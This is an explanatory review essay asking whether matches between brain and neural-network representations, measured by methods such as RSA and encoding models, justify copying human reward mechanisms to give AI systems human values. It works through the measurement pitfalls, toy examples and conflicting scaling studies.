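# Does similarity between brain and neural-network representations justify brain-inspired value learning?

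## What is the argument from similar representations to brain-inspired values?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units with adjustable connections between them. Training changes the strength of those connections until the network does its task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Brains also learn by changing connections between cells. For some years, neuroscientists have shown the same pictures and sentences to people (or monkeys) and to networks, compared the activity inside the two, and found that it partly matches.

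Some researchers think this match may help with AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and conduct accord with what people want. They reason that if networks already resemble brains in how they represent the world, engineers might give AI systems human values by copying how people learn from reward and come to care about things.

A representation is the pattern of activity by which a brain or network encodes something, such as an image or a sentence. Representational similarity is how closely two systems match in which things they represent as alike and which as different. For example, a brain and a network match if both respond to a wolf much as they respond to a dog, and quite differently to a bus. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, lists six names for this idea. Five contain the word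 "alignment", which in this context does not refer to an AI system's goals. The survey also separates three things that researchers do with representations: measure how similar two systems are, map both into a shared space, or change one system to make it more like the other. Of the three, only measuring similarity shows how brain-like a network already is.

### Rewards and values in one child

When a hungry three-year-old tastes mango for the first time, the sight and taste of the fruit set off a pattern of activity in her brain that is more similar to the pattern for a peach than to the one for a shoe. This pattern is her representation of the mango, and by itself it does not make the mango good or bad.

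Her reward function makes it good. A reward function is the rule that sets how good or bad an outcome is for a learner, and so directs its learning. She didn't have to be taught that sugar is good when she is hungry. That is one of her innate drives, the inborn part of an animal's reward function, along with pain and the wish for company. The reward depends on the state of her body as well as on the fruit. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of what neuroscience could offer AI safety, points out that many inborn rewards shrink as an animal gets more of them and can even turn unpleasant. In conventional reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, the reward function stays fixed.

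Suppose the mango tastes better than she expected. The difference between the reward a learner expected and the reward it got is the reward prediction error, and it serves as a teaching signal. Her brain's learning rule determines how that signal changes its connections. After a few mangoes, she brightens when her father lifts the shopping bag onto the table, before she has tasted anything, because she has learned what tends to follow. She now has a value function for such situations, which estimates the reward still to come from each one.

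Two years later, she cuts the last mango in half and takes one half outside to a friend who is crying, so she gets less sugar. To explain this by saying that she cares about her friend is to talk about her values, meaning what an agent cares about and acts on. Values in this sense differ from a "value function", which is a forecast of reward, whereas her friend's happiness is something she wants.

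We have only theories about how the forecast and the caring are connected. Kaj Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* connects them closely by defining human values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function. Steven Byrnes argues in *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety* that all human desires, including compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from a reward function centered on the hypothalamus and brainstem, two evolutionarily old parts of the brain. If Byrnes is right, the half mango on the doorstep comes from some inborn drive and everything the child has learned on top of it.

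A reinforcement-learning system has counterparts to most of this. The activity of its units is its representation, the algorithm that adjusts its connections is its learning rule, and engineers supply its reward function by writing it or training it on human judgments. Many systems also learn a value function. But engineers do not know how to reliably set what these systems end up caring about, if "caring" is the right word.

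### Why value learning is hard

Value learning means getting an AI system to acquire human values from examples, feedback or a designed reward function. One obstacle is that human values have no agreed definition. Sotala finds no satisfactory one and argues that preference, the usual substitute, is inadequate. Beren Millidge, in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), calls the term "almost intentionally nebulous" and asks what values are computationally, hoping that a better account of them would make value learning easier. Values also change over time and with context, so *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, treats alignment as something that needs regular monitoring throughout a system's life and expresses doubt that any single mechanism will be enough.

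A second obstacle lies in reading values off behavior. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches what someone does and works backwards to the reward function that would explain it. Bayes' rule gives the recipe:

$$P(R \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R)\,P(R)$$

Here $\zeta$ is the observed sequence of situations and actions, and $R$ is a candidate reward function. A candidate is more probable if it was plausible to begin with and if someone pursuing it would probably have acted as observed. To calculate how probable the actions are under a candidate, the observer has to assume something about how the person understands the situation. Standard methods assume that the person understands it correctly and plans well, apart from some noise.

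Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, show how this goes wrong. Their Alice wants coffee and would much rather go to a family bakery than to a fast-food place. The bakery stands in a closed courtyard, which she could reach by cutting through an unlocked building. She does not know that the building is unlocked, so she goes for fast food. An observer who overlooks her ignorance concludes that she prefers fast food. The remedy they propose is to infer two things together, the reward function $R$ and the person's own simplified picture of how the world works, $\tilde{T}$:

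$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\,P(R, \tilde{T})$$

They tested both methods on simulated walkers in three small mazes. When a walker did not understand the shortcuts, the program that inferred only rewards identified the wrong favorite with high confidence. The program that also inferred the walker's concepts identified the right one, although the walker had reached it in only one of three demonstrations. A hundred human participants judged the same routes, and their judgments were much closer to the second program's.

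Rane and colleagues give an upper limit on the gap in performance between the two approaches. It is proportional to the largest possible reward, to the mismatch between the person's picture of the world and the real one, and to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the weight the learner puts on the future. This last factor is 90 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 9,900 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so misreading people's concepts can reduce performance more in a system that gives the future more weight. The experiment uses toy mazes with two goals each and represents a value as a number, so it shows how the error arises but not how large it would be in real use.

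### Where similar representations might help

Alice's observer fails because the two of them divide the city into different concepts. If networks and people divided the world into the same concepts, this kind of mismatch would cause fewer failures, which is the most direct reason for alignment researchers to care about representational similarity. They call the task of matching concepts between minds ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things and categories a mind uses to understand the world. Someone who wants an AI system to avoid harm has to find whatever in the system corresponds to "harm". If the system's representations overlap strongly with ours, such a counterpart probably exists. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) even argue in *Concept Alignment* that this matching has to come before any attempt to align values.

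Similarity might also be evidence for the natural abstractions hypothesis, the conjecture that the world itself falls into convenient summaries that most or all minds end up using. Temperature, for example, summarizes the motion of countless molecules in a gas. This hypothesis is bolder than the claim that people and present-day networks have similar representations, and needs stronger evidence, because it attributes the similarity to the structure of the world rather than to something brains and networks happen to share. If it held, researchers could expect even very unfamiliar AI systems to have recognizable concepts.

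The most speculative hope is to transfer representations directly from brain recordings to a network. Engineers can already steer a network's output by adding a fixed pattern, known as a steering vector, to its internal activity. Perhaps they could derive such patterns from the brain activity of people thinking about, for example, fairness or a friend in distress. This would require a reliable mapping between brain activity and network activity, and the more similar the representations are, the more likely engineers are to find one.

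All three reasons concern how a system understands the world. The case for brain-inspired value learning asks for more than understanding.

### The argument, step by step

Laid out in full, it runs as follows.

1. Networks and brains represent the world alike. This is an empirical claim, which experiments can support or undermine.
2. So networks and brains probably work alike. This is an inference, from what two systems produce to how they produce it.
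3. So the mechanisms that give people their values would give AI systems similar values. This is a further inference, from one kind of learner to another.
4. So we should copy those mechanisms. This is a judgment about what is desirable, and no brain recording could settle it.

Few people defend the whole argument in one place. Jacob Cannell comes closest, in the 2022 essay *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*. Cannell starts from the finding that large networks predict activity in parts of the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) very well, in some cases almost as well as noise in the recordings allows, and that the fit generally improves as networks grow larger and more capable. Cannell's explanation is that both the networks and the matching regions of cortex learn to predict their input, so they arrive at the same solutions. From this shared cause, Cannell infers that they also work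 in similar ways. On this view, artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the broad abilities of a human mind, will be "familiar and anthropomorphic".

"Work alike" can mean several things. Mineault and colleagues adopt a framework that divides any learning system into its architecture (how the parts connect), its learning rule and its objective, and add that the environment also matters. Two systems might share one of these and differ in the rest. Adam Marblestone, writing in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, thinks that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules, and that the lessons left to learn from the brain are about its training signals, the rewards and errors that determine what a learner learns. Someone who accepts that similar representations imply similar workings still has to decide whether the similarity extends to training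 signals.

Cannell appeals to evolution to extend the argument from how brains work to what they value. On this account, evolution also had to produce powerful learners that aim at something other than their own power, and it roughly succeeded through empathy and love. Cannell argues that engineers can do the same, and do it better, just as they built highly capable networks loosely modeled on biology. Mineault and colleagues argue more cautiously that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that evolution has constrained their brains in ways that let them learn from a society and take part in it. Understanding how the brain imposes those constraints might help researchers build similar ones into AI systems.

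An obvious objection to the final judgment is that people are not especially safe. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that humans wage war, favor their own family and party, and often fail to cooperate with outsiders. They propose copying the brain selectively. Researchers would infer its reward functions, screen them, and build in the ones they want while leaving out any that lead to aggression, power-seeking or flattery. To do this, the designers would need their own standard for choosing which reward functions to keep.

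### Three conclusions of rising strength

People who point to brain-like representations in support of brain-inspired alignment can have quite different conclusions in mind.

The most modest claim is that we can tell an AI about human values more easily because it shares our concepts. This claim depends on little beyond the first step of the argument, and the maze experiments illustrate why shared concepts would help. But it covers only understanding, and an AI could understand our values without sharing them, as a con artist can understand a victim's hopes without caring about them.

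A stronger conclusion is that the AI learns from reward as we do. If so, engineers could predict how a reward function would affect a system from how similar rewards affect people and animals. Similarity in how brains and networks encode pictures or sentences is only indirect evidence for this. Direct evidence would have to come from the learning itself, such as whether both use reward prediction errors in the same way.

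The strongest conclusion is that the AI will come to care about what we care about. Learning the way we do would not be enough for that. Marblestone observes that the learning parts of a squirrel's brain have largely the same structure as ours, yet squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn social deception, because other, mostly inborn parts of the brain reward different things. An AI that learned exactly as a child does, but with a different reward function or a very different upbringing, might know that the friend on the doorstep is unhappy and that half a mango would help, but still not share it.

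Cannell sees the same gap and thinks the hard part is connecting an AI's knowledge of others' values to its own motivation. An AI raised among other agents learns their values with almost no extra work, because it has to model their goals to predict them. Cannell's proposed agents start by seeking power over their surroundings, since they need some drive to learn at all, and are supposed to move from selfishness to altruism before they mature. Cannell concedes that balancing the two can be tricky.

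## What does a similarity score between a network and a brain show?

The claim that networks and brains represent the world similarly is based on scores for how well their activity matches. Most of these scores come from representational similarity analysis or an encoding model, and a high score means something different for each method.

### Comparing distances

Suppose researchers show a monkey and a neural network the same 100 photographs. For each photograph, electrodes in the monkey's visual cortex record a list of firing rates, and the network produces a list of unit activations. The two lists have different lengths, and nobody knows which neuron corresponds to which unit, if any does.

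Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, gets around this by first comparing patterns only within each system. If $x_i$ is the network's pattern for photograph $i$ and $y_i$ is the monkey's, the researcher calculates the distance between every pair of photographs, once for each system:

$$D^{\text{net}}_{ij} = d(x_i, x_j), \qquad D^{\text{brain}}_{ij} = d(y_i, y_j)$$

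A hundred photographs make 4,950 pairs, so the result is two lists of 4,950 distances. The RSA score is the correlation between the lists:

$$\text{RSA} = \operatorname{corr}\left(D^{\text{net}}, D^{\text{brain}}\right)$$

The similarity score is near 1 if the wolf is close to the dog and far from the bus in both systems, and the remaining pairs follow the same pattern in both.

The researcher also has to choose a measure of distance, such as straight-line (Euclidean) distance or one minus the correlation between two patterns. Software such as *DNNBrain*, a toolbox for comparing networks with brains, leaves this choice to the user. The choice can matter when two photographs evoke only noise. Their patterns are uncorrelated, so the correlation formula puts them far apart even though no later stage of the brain could distinguish which one the monkey was looking at.

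### Predicting responses

An encoding model predicts the brain's activity from the network's. For each recording site $v$ (an electrode, or a voxel, the small block of tissue that a brain scanner measures), the researcher fits a weighted sum of the network's units:

$$\hat{y}_{iv} = b_v + \sum_k \beta_{kv}\, x_{ik}$$

A network layer may have thousands of units when there are only a few hundred photographs. Many different sets of weights will then fit the recordings perfectly, noise included. Researchers guard against this by penalizing large weights and by cross-validation: they split the photographs into, say, five groups, fit the weights on four, predict the responses to the fifth, and rotate until every group has had its turn. The accuracy on held-out photographs is the brain score. One common version is the share of the variation that the model predicts:

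$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_{iv} - \hat{y}_{iv})^2}{\sum_i (y_{iv} - \bar{y}_v)^2}$$

Perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the site's average response every time scores 0. xcorr's *How can a neural network be like the brain?* (2023) says that scores like these reduce a hard philosophical question to comparing numbers, with higher treated as better.

No model scores 1 on real recordings, because neurons respond differently to the same photograph on different occasions. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given that noise. If half the variation in a site's responses repeats from one viewing to the next and the other half is noise, the ceiling for $R^2$ is 0.5, and a model with a raw score of 0.4 has captured 80% of the repeatable variation. Averaging over four viewings cancels some of the noise and raises the ceiling to 0.8. Researchers often report the corrected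 figure, so a reported 80% may correspond to a raw score half that size. A network that reaches the ceiling has only matched a perfect model's score on those recordings, which is easier to do when the recordings are noisier.

In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose testing whether a network's activity matches an animal's as closely as another animal's does, so that the standard doesn't depend on noise alone. They would also require the network's behavior to match.

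A network may also predict a brain recording very well while the recording predicts the network badly, which is why The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* warns against treating predictive accuracy as similarity. A large network can represent everything that a brain region represents, along with much that the region does not.

### Perfect similarity, opposite preferences

A tiny example shows what even a perfect score leaves out. Take two AI systems with two units each. In both, the first unit is active when someone gets help, and the second when someone gets hurt. Show them three events: a nurse comforts a child (A), a bully pinches the child (B), and the nurse gives the child a vaccination, which helps and hurts at once (C). Both systems respond with the same patterns:

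$$A = (1,0), \qquad B = (0,1), \qquad C = (1,1)$$

The distances are therefore the same too:

$$d(A,B) = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41, \qquad d(A,C) = 1, \qquad d(B,C) = 1$$

The RSA score is exactly 1. An encoding model also scores 1, since each unit in one system has an exact copy in the other.

Each system's preferences depend on its read-out, the weights $w$ that turn a pattern $x$ into a value, $w \cdot x$. One system could have $w = (2,-1)$ and the other $w = (-2,1)$.

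| Event | Pattern | Value with $w=(2,-1)$ | Value with $w=(-2,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: comfort | (1, 0) | 2 | −2 |
| C: vaccination | (1, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| B: pinch | (0, 1) | −1 | 1 |

Both systems classify what is happening to the child in exactly the same way, but one ranks comforting highest and pinching lowest, while the other ranks the actions in the opposite order.

Recording from more units would not necessarily reveal the difference in preferences, even if those units included the read-out, where the preferences show up as activity. With the read-out as a third unit, the kind system's patterns become (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, −1) and (1, 1, 1), and the cruel system's are the same with the sign of the last number flipped. The distances are now $\sqrt{11}$, $\sqrt{2}$ and $\sqrt{5}$ in both systems, because flipping the sign reflects the whole arrangement, and a reflection leaves every straight-line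 distance unchanged. An encoding model would again predict perfectly, by fitting a weight of −1 to the third unit. To notice the difference, a researcher would have to look at the sign of that weight and know what the unit's activity leads each system to do.

*Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that a linear read-out uses a single projection of the patterns, whereas the full table of distances, once adjusted for noise, captures the information available to any linear read-out. The distances in the example therefore show only that a system could prefer comfort to pinching, or the reverse.

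### The same preferences, different representations

Two systems can also have the same preferences but a low similarity score. A third system has the patterns (1, 0), (1, 0.5) and (2, 0.5) for the three events, and its read-out is $w = (2,-6)$. It assigns them the values 2, −1 and 1, so it has the same preferences as the kind system. But the distances between its patterns are 0.5, 1.12 and 1, which put comfort and pinching closest together, where the kind system puts them furthest apart. The RSA score between the two systems is about −0.98, close to the minimum of −1. Yet a linear mapping converts either set of patterns into the other without error, so an encoding model still gives the maximum score of 1.

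Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this freedom goes in networks simple enough to analyze completely. Their networks have two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps, so the output is $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$ and the representation in the middle is $h = W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1) = W_2 W_1$$

Someone can therefore rotate, stretch or skew the middle representation with $Q$ and undo the change in the next layer without changing the network's outputs. Braun and colleagues derived equations for all the weights that solve a given task equally well. Most of these solutions allow almost any representation. In a task about where items belong in a family tree, they found weights that solved it perfectly while the items' representations traced the outline of an elephant.

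They then moved networks at random among equally good solutions and compared them as a neuroscientist would. Linear prediction worked slightly better between networks that computed the same function than between networks that computed different ones, but the kind of solution affected it much more than the function did. RSA scores changed unpredictably whenever a network could use arbitrary representations.

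An important exception is the set of solutions with the smallest possible weights, which minimize $\lVert W_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert W_2 \rVert^2$. The training data completely determine the similarities between stimulus representations in these solutions, so two such networks trained on the same task must get a perfect RSA score. The same is true of solutions that are robust to random changes in the weights, provided both networks are the same type of solution. Robustness to input noise or good performance on new data does not guarantee this.

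Real networks are nonlinear, and Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a nonlinear network that recognizes handwritten digits. They reshaped its representations of 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing its answer to any image in the training set. They had to do this deliberately, because ordinary training from small weights had given the network representations that reflected the task. They note that common training methods seem to favor such solutions. The result proves that networks can give the same answers with very different representations, but it doesn't show how often this happens in networks that nobody has deliberately altered.

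### How a network can match for the wrong reasons

Two systems that respond to different things can also get a high similarity score because of the stimuli used to compare them. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call this the mimic effect. For example, one system might respond only to how shiny objects are and another only to their shape. If the shiny objects in the test set happen to be round and the dull ones have legs, as with light bulbs, balloons and dogs, both systems will represent the same objects as alike.

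Their simplest demonstration uses two formulas instead of networks. One computes the similarity of two objects only from the straight-line distance between them in a space of features, and the other only from the angle between their directions from the origin. For a set of birds and bicycles, objects that were near each other also lay in similar directions, and the two formulas' similarities correlated strongly. For dogs and airplanes from the same imaginary population, nearby objects did not reliably lie in similar directions, and the correlation was low even though the formulas were the same. Dujmović and colleagues call this dependence on the test set the modulation effect.

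Dujmović and colleagues then tested real networks and real brains. They took photographs that other researchers had shown to macaques and added a small patch to each, whose position indicated the object's category. Categories that produced similar activity in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects, got patches in nearby positions. Networks trained on these pictures relied only on the patch, and without it their accuracy fell to about chance. Yet by RSA, these networks matched the monkeys' cortex as well as networks that had learned to recognize the objects themselves. When the patch positions were unrelated to the monkeys' brain activity, the score dropped.

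The earlier match could have resulted from using the brain data to place the patches. A further experiment, with recordings from people, therefore used only the natural hierarchy of the categories. A single pixel's position indicated each image's category, with pixels for living things placed near one another and pixels for faces nearer still. Networks that relied on the pixel again matched human inferior temporal cortex as well as normal networks did. Most collections of photographs have this sort of hierarchy, and cats resemble dogs in color, texture and outline, so a network that relied on any one of those features could produce a similar match.

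Dujmović and colleagues do not claim that hidden features of this kind explain the high scores in published studies. Showing that would require finding the features. They also do not object to RSA as a statistic, and recommend using it to test stated hypotheses, for instance by comparing the distances measured in a brain with those expected if brightness drove its responses. The more recent *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) describes another hazard, in which symmetries among the stimuli produce misleading scores.

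Encoding models have the same weakness, since a network that responds to texture can predict a brain region that responds to shape when texture and shape are correlated. In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) examined which visual features drive predictions in Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict neural and behavioral data. They concluded that a network's success at predicting activity in inferior temporal cortex is a poor measure of its similarity to that region.

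A network's similarity score may also depend on how varied its activity is. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, measured roughly how many independent directions a network's activity varies in across natural images, which is its dimensionality. Networks with higher dimensionality tended to better predict responses in monkey and human visual cortex, including responses to images not used for fitting. This could be because a regression with more varied inputs can fit more response patterns, whether or not the network is brain-like. But Elmoznino and Bonner also found that these networks were better at learning new categories, so high dimensionality may be a feature that good visual systems share. The correlation is consistent with both explanations.

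In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) reject the deflationary reading. They point out that early layers of a network tend to match early visual areas best and later layers match later areas, an order that high dimensionality alone would not produce. But the order could still come from other properties that change steadily from early to late stages in both systems, such as how much of the image each unit responds to.

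### Choosing the measure

The third system in the toy example was either an almost completely bad match or a perfect one, depending on the measure, because each measure ignores different changes to a representation. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) makes this point about the standard measures. Some preserve distances, some compare the tuning of individual units, and some test only what a linear mapping can recover. None of these is a mistake, but they measure different kinds of similarity.

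The disagreement between measures changes which networks look most brain-like, as Soni, Srivastava, Kording and Khosla reported in *Conclusions about Neural Network to Brain Alignment are Profoundly Impacted by the Similarity Measure*, first released in 2024. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) compares regression with RSA and finds neither better in every case. High scores on two measures are also not always separate pieces of evidence. According to The Transmitter, RSA and centered kernel alignment, another popular measure, become formally equivalent once RSA includes a step that subtracts the average.

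The score also depends on how flexibly the researcher fits the network to the brain data. Storrs and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well*, compared nine networks of very different designs, with between 8 and 201 layers. Reweighting each network's features to fit the brain data improved the match by 124%, so much of the final agreement came from the fitting. A comparison that uses flexible fitting can still be informative. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes allowing the kind of mapping needed to translate one animal's brain activity into another's. These mappings predict activity well and still distinguish one brain area from another.

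*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* directly adjusts activity to increase its similarity score with brain data. Some of the resulting patterns scored highly without encoding task-relevant information the way the brain data did, even with some forms of cross-validated regression. What counted as a "good" score varied with the measure and the dataset, so there is no general threshold above which a network is brain-like.

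Yamins and Nayebi think the disagreement among measures matters less than it seems, at least for hard tasks. They consider networks that solve such a task with no unnecessary parts, and prove that if a linear mapping connects two of them at two successive layers, at least a fraction $m/d$ of their individual units must also match. Here $d$ is the number of units in the layer, and $m$ is the smallest number of nonlinear units with which any such network could do the task. If a task needs 900 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 90% must match. On this account, loose and strict measures converge when a task needs nearly all of a layer's units.

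Brains and large networks may have many more components than a task requires, so it is uncertain how closely the theorem describes them. The theorem also assumes that the two systems already solve the same task. If a network and a person both have to recognize a crying child, that could make their representations similar, but the theorem doesn't cover how either will respond to the crying unless the response is part of the shared task.

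### From prediction to mechanism

Suppose a network passes all these checks. It is still a further step to say that it works like the brain. Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin argued in 2023 that researchers often take this step by a logical error. Nearly everyone in the field accepts that if a model does what the brain does, it will predict the brain's activity. Many then observe that a model predicts the brain's activity and conclude that it does what the brain does. In symbols:

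$$Q \rightarrow P, \quad P, \quad \text{therefore } Q$$

Inferring that a model does what the brain does because it predicts the brain is affirming the consequent. The inference fails because different mechanisms can perform the same function. A tide table, for example, predicts the height of the sea but does not work by gravity. Guest and Martin say the field already accepts this principle. They want researchers to first state which mechanism they think produces a phenomenon, then build a model that has it, and only then look for a correlation. They also note that the reverse inference is valid: if a model that does what the brain does must predict the brain, then a model that fails to predict it does not do what the brain does.

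As a point about deduction, this is plainly right. But scientists seldom deduce mechanisms from data, and evidence that proves nothing can still raise a probability. If $M$ is the hypothesis that a network shares a brain region's mechanism and $E$ is a high score, then

$$\frac{P(M \mid E)}{P(\text{not } M \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid M)}{P(E \mid \text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)}$$

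Suppose someone initially gives $M$ a 20% probability and expects a network with the right mechanism to score highly 90% of the time. If networks with the wrong mechanism score highly 60% of the time, a high score raises the probability of $M$ to only 27%. If those networks score highly 10% of the time, a high score raises it to 69%.

The dispute depends on how easily a network without a brain-like mechanism can get a high score. Yamins and Nayebi argue that a match is extremely unlikely by chance, because neurons and network units both compute complicated nonlinear functions of their inputs, and two arbitrary collections of such functions would almost never be linear mixtures of each other. Yet they acknowledge that untrained networks with good architectures already predict brain activity well above chance. The serious alternatives to a brain-like mechanism are other working networks, not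 random functions. Results from patch-reading networks, and from nine different designs that all fit the same region, suggest that high scores are fairly common among these alternatives. A high score therefore supports a shared mechanism, but usually by less than its size suggests.

### Letting the model choose the stimuli

A high score is harder to earn in a closed-loop experiment than in a test on ready-made photographs. Researchers fit an encoding model, use it to find or create stimuli that it predicts will produce an unusual response, and then test whether the brain responds that way.

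In 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used a network to synthesize images meant to activate chosen sites in macaque V4, an intermediate visual area. The images pushed activity at those sites beyond the levels that natural images had evoked. In 2024, Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to choose new sentences that would increase or suppress activity in the human language network, and new participants' responses changed in the predicted directions.

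Such experiments test more than correlation does, because they remove the coincidences that let a wrong model succeed. For example, if one of the patch-reading networks were used to design an image that would strongly excite a monkey's object-recognition neurons, the image would presumably have a patch in the right corner, which would probably have little effect on the neurons. Similarly, if texture and shape go together in ordinary photographs, a model that uses the wrong one will eventually produce an image in which they differ.

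A successful test of this kind is good evidence that the model has captured what excites a region, including in cases unlike those it was fitted on. Two different mechanisms could still respond alike to every image anyone tries. The kind and cruel systems, for example, would both pass. An image of a nurse comforting a child excites the "help" unit in both, so a model of one would control the other's unit perfectly. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to excite the unit directly and watch whether the system moved toward the child or away.

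### What a high score licenses

A cross-validated brain score close to a high noise ceiling is evidence that, for stimuli like those tested, a simple weighted sum of the network's activations can extract most of the repeatable information in the recorded brain activity. If the scores came from brain regions and stimuli that involve hurt, an engineer would have reason to expect the network to contain a counterpart to the brain's representation of "someone is hurt". Scores for pictures of chairs and airplanes would give the engineer much less reason to expect one.

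A high RSA score supports the claim that, among the tested stimuli, those that produce similar activity in one system tend to produce similar activity in the other. Whether this amounts to having similar representations is partly a philosophical question. Dujmović and colleagues describe a view, holism, on which a representation gets its content from its relations to the system's other representations, so a holist can accept a high RSA score as similarity by definition. On the rival view, content depends on what in the outside world a pattern responds to, so the patch-reading networks represent something quite different from what the monkeys represent. Because of the modulation effect, even a holist has to specify which stimuli the similarity holds for.

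Neither score shows the read-out, which is how activity leads to choices. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) takes a step toward showing this by judging similarity measures on whether they separate models that behave differently. A test for values would have to be more specific. It would put both systems in situations where helping requires a sacrifice, and check whether the activity that makes a person help also makes the network help.

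## Where do networks and brains represent the world alike, and where do they differ?

Most comparisons between networks and brains study people or monkeys looking at pictures, or people listening to stories or reading sentences. In both cases, networks predict brain activity far better than chance but leave much of it unexplained. The main dispute is whether the match keeps improving as networks become more capable.

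### The early rise in vision

In 2013 and 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex with networks trained only on labeled pictures to name the object shown. The networks' units responded to images much as the neurons did. One of these networks even correlated more strongly with the neurons' responses than a network trained directly to predict those responses.

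Brain-Score turned such comparisons into a public ranking in 2018. In those years, networks that did better on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, also tended to predict activity in inferior temporal cortex better. Cannell's 2022 argument relies on this trend. Many vision scientists hoped that ordinary engineering progress would keep producing better models of the brain.

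### Do better networks still match better?

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that the trend has reversed. As networks' accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs rose to about 70%, they got better at predicting Brain-Score's recordings from inferior temporal cortex, until they explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. More accurate networks explained less of it.

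Anyone can submit a network to Brain-Score without saying how they trained it, so Linsley and colleagues repeated the comparison with several hundred networks from TIMM, a public library of vision models spanning a decade. They used neural recordings from monkeys that looked at different parts of natural photographs. 111 of the networks were about as accurate as people, and four were more accurate. Among the most accurate networks, higher accuracy again went with a worse match to the neurons. EVA-02, a 2023 network that is more accurate than people, matched the neurons no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019.

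Researchers also compared which parts of a picture people and networks use. In an online game, people highlighted the parts of a photograph they considered most useful for recognizing the object. Researchers can make a similar map for a network by calculating how much each pixel affects its decision. The best-matching network captured about half of the variation in the human maps, and more accurate networks matched them less well. Many of those networks relied on backgrounds, textures or watermarks.

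Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared 594 vision networks with brain scans of four people who had each viewed thousands of everyday photographs for the Natural Scenes Dataset. They measured similarity with centered kernel alignment, a method related to RSA. Similarity to the brain correlated with ImageNet accuracy at 0.53, which means accuracy accounts for about 28% of the variation in similarity among the networks. The correlations with accuracy on seven variants of the test were between 0.46 and 0.53. Similarity rose more slowly at higher accuracy, but they saw no decline.

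Shen and colleagues also followed some networks through training. One family of vision networks reached about 85% of its final similarity to the brain in the first 20% of training, while accuracy climbed more slowly. They suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step toward high performance. The order of events is weak evidence for this, because early training might produce simple features, such as edges and patches of color, that raise the similarity score whatever strategy the network later learns for naming objects.

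Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks themselves, so that they could vary size, design and training data separately. They tested how well each network predicted neurons in four visual areas of the monkey brain, from the earliest (V1) to inferior temporal cortex. They also tested behavior, meaning whether the network confused the same objects that primates confuse. Two curves summarize how the scores grew with the computing power spent on training:

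$$S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}, \qquad S_{\text{behavior}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training, in units of $10^{13}$, and the best possible score is 1. On this curve, the neural score cannot exceed 0.48 for any $C$. Increasing training from $10^{19}$ to $10^{21}$ operations would raise the neural score from 0.42 to 0.45 and the behavioral score from 0.39 to 0.54.

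The behavioral curve approaches a perfect score so slowly that reaching 0.9 would take roughly $10^{32}$ operations, far more than any training run to date. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their curves may not hold beyond the range they tested. Even if a network and a monkey confused exactly the same objects, they might use different parts of the picture.

The kind of data also mattered, as training on handwritten digits barely improved the match to the brain. For a fixed amount of computing power, adding more pictures improved the match more than using a bigger network. Some convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, matched brain data fairly well even before training.

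### What could explain the disagreement

The choice of networks is probably not the main reason, since Linsley and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both drew on TIMM.

The choice of measure doesn't seem to be enough to explain the different results either. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used an encoding model, as Linsley and colleagues did, but with the same human scans as Shen and colleagues. Like Shen and colleagues, they found that networks with higher ImageNet performance matched the brain better. In an area that responds to pictures of bodies, the typical network reached about 60% of the noise ceiling.

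That leaves the brain data as a likely cause. Electrodes in a monkey's brain record from small groups of neurons, whereas each voxel in a human scan combines the activity of a great many. Differences between networks that show up in individual neurons could disappear when that activity is combined.

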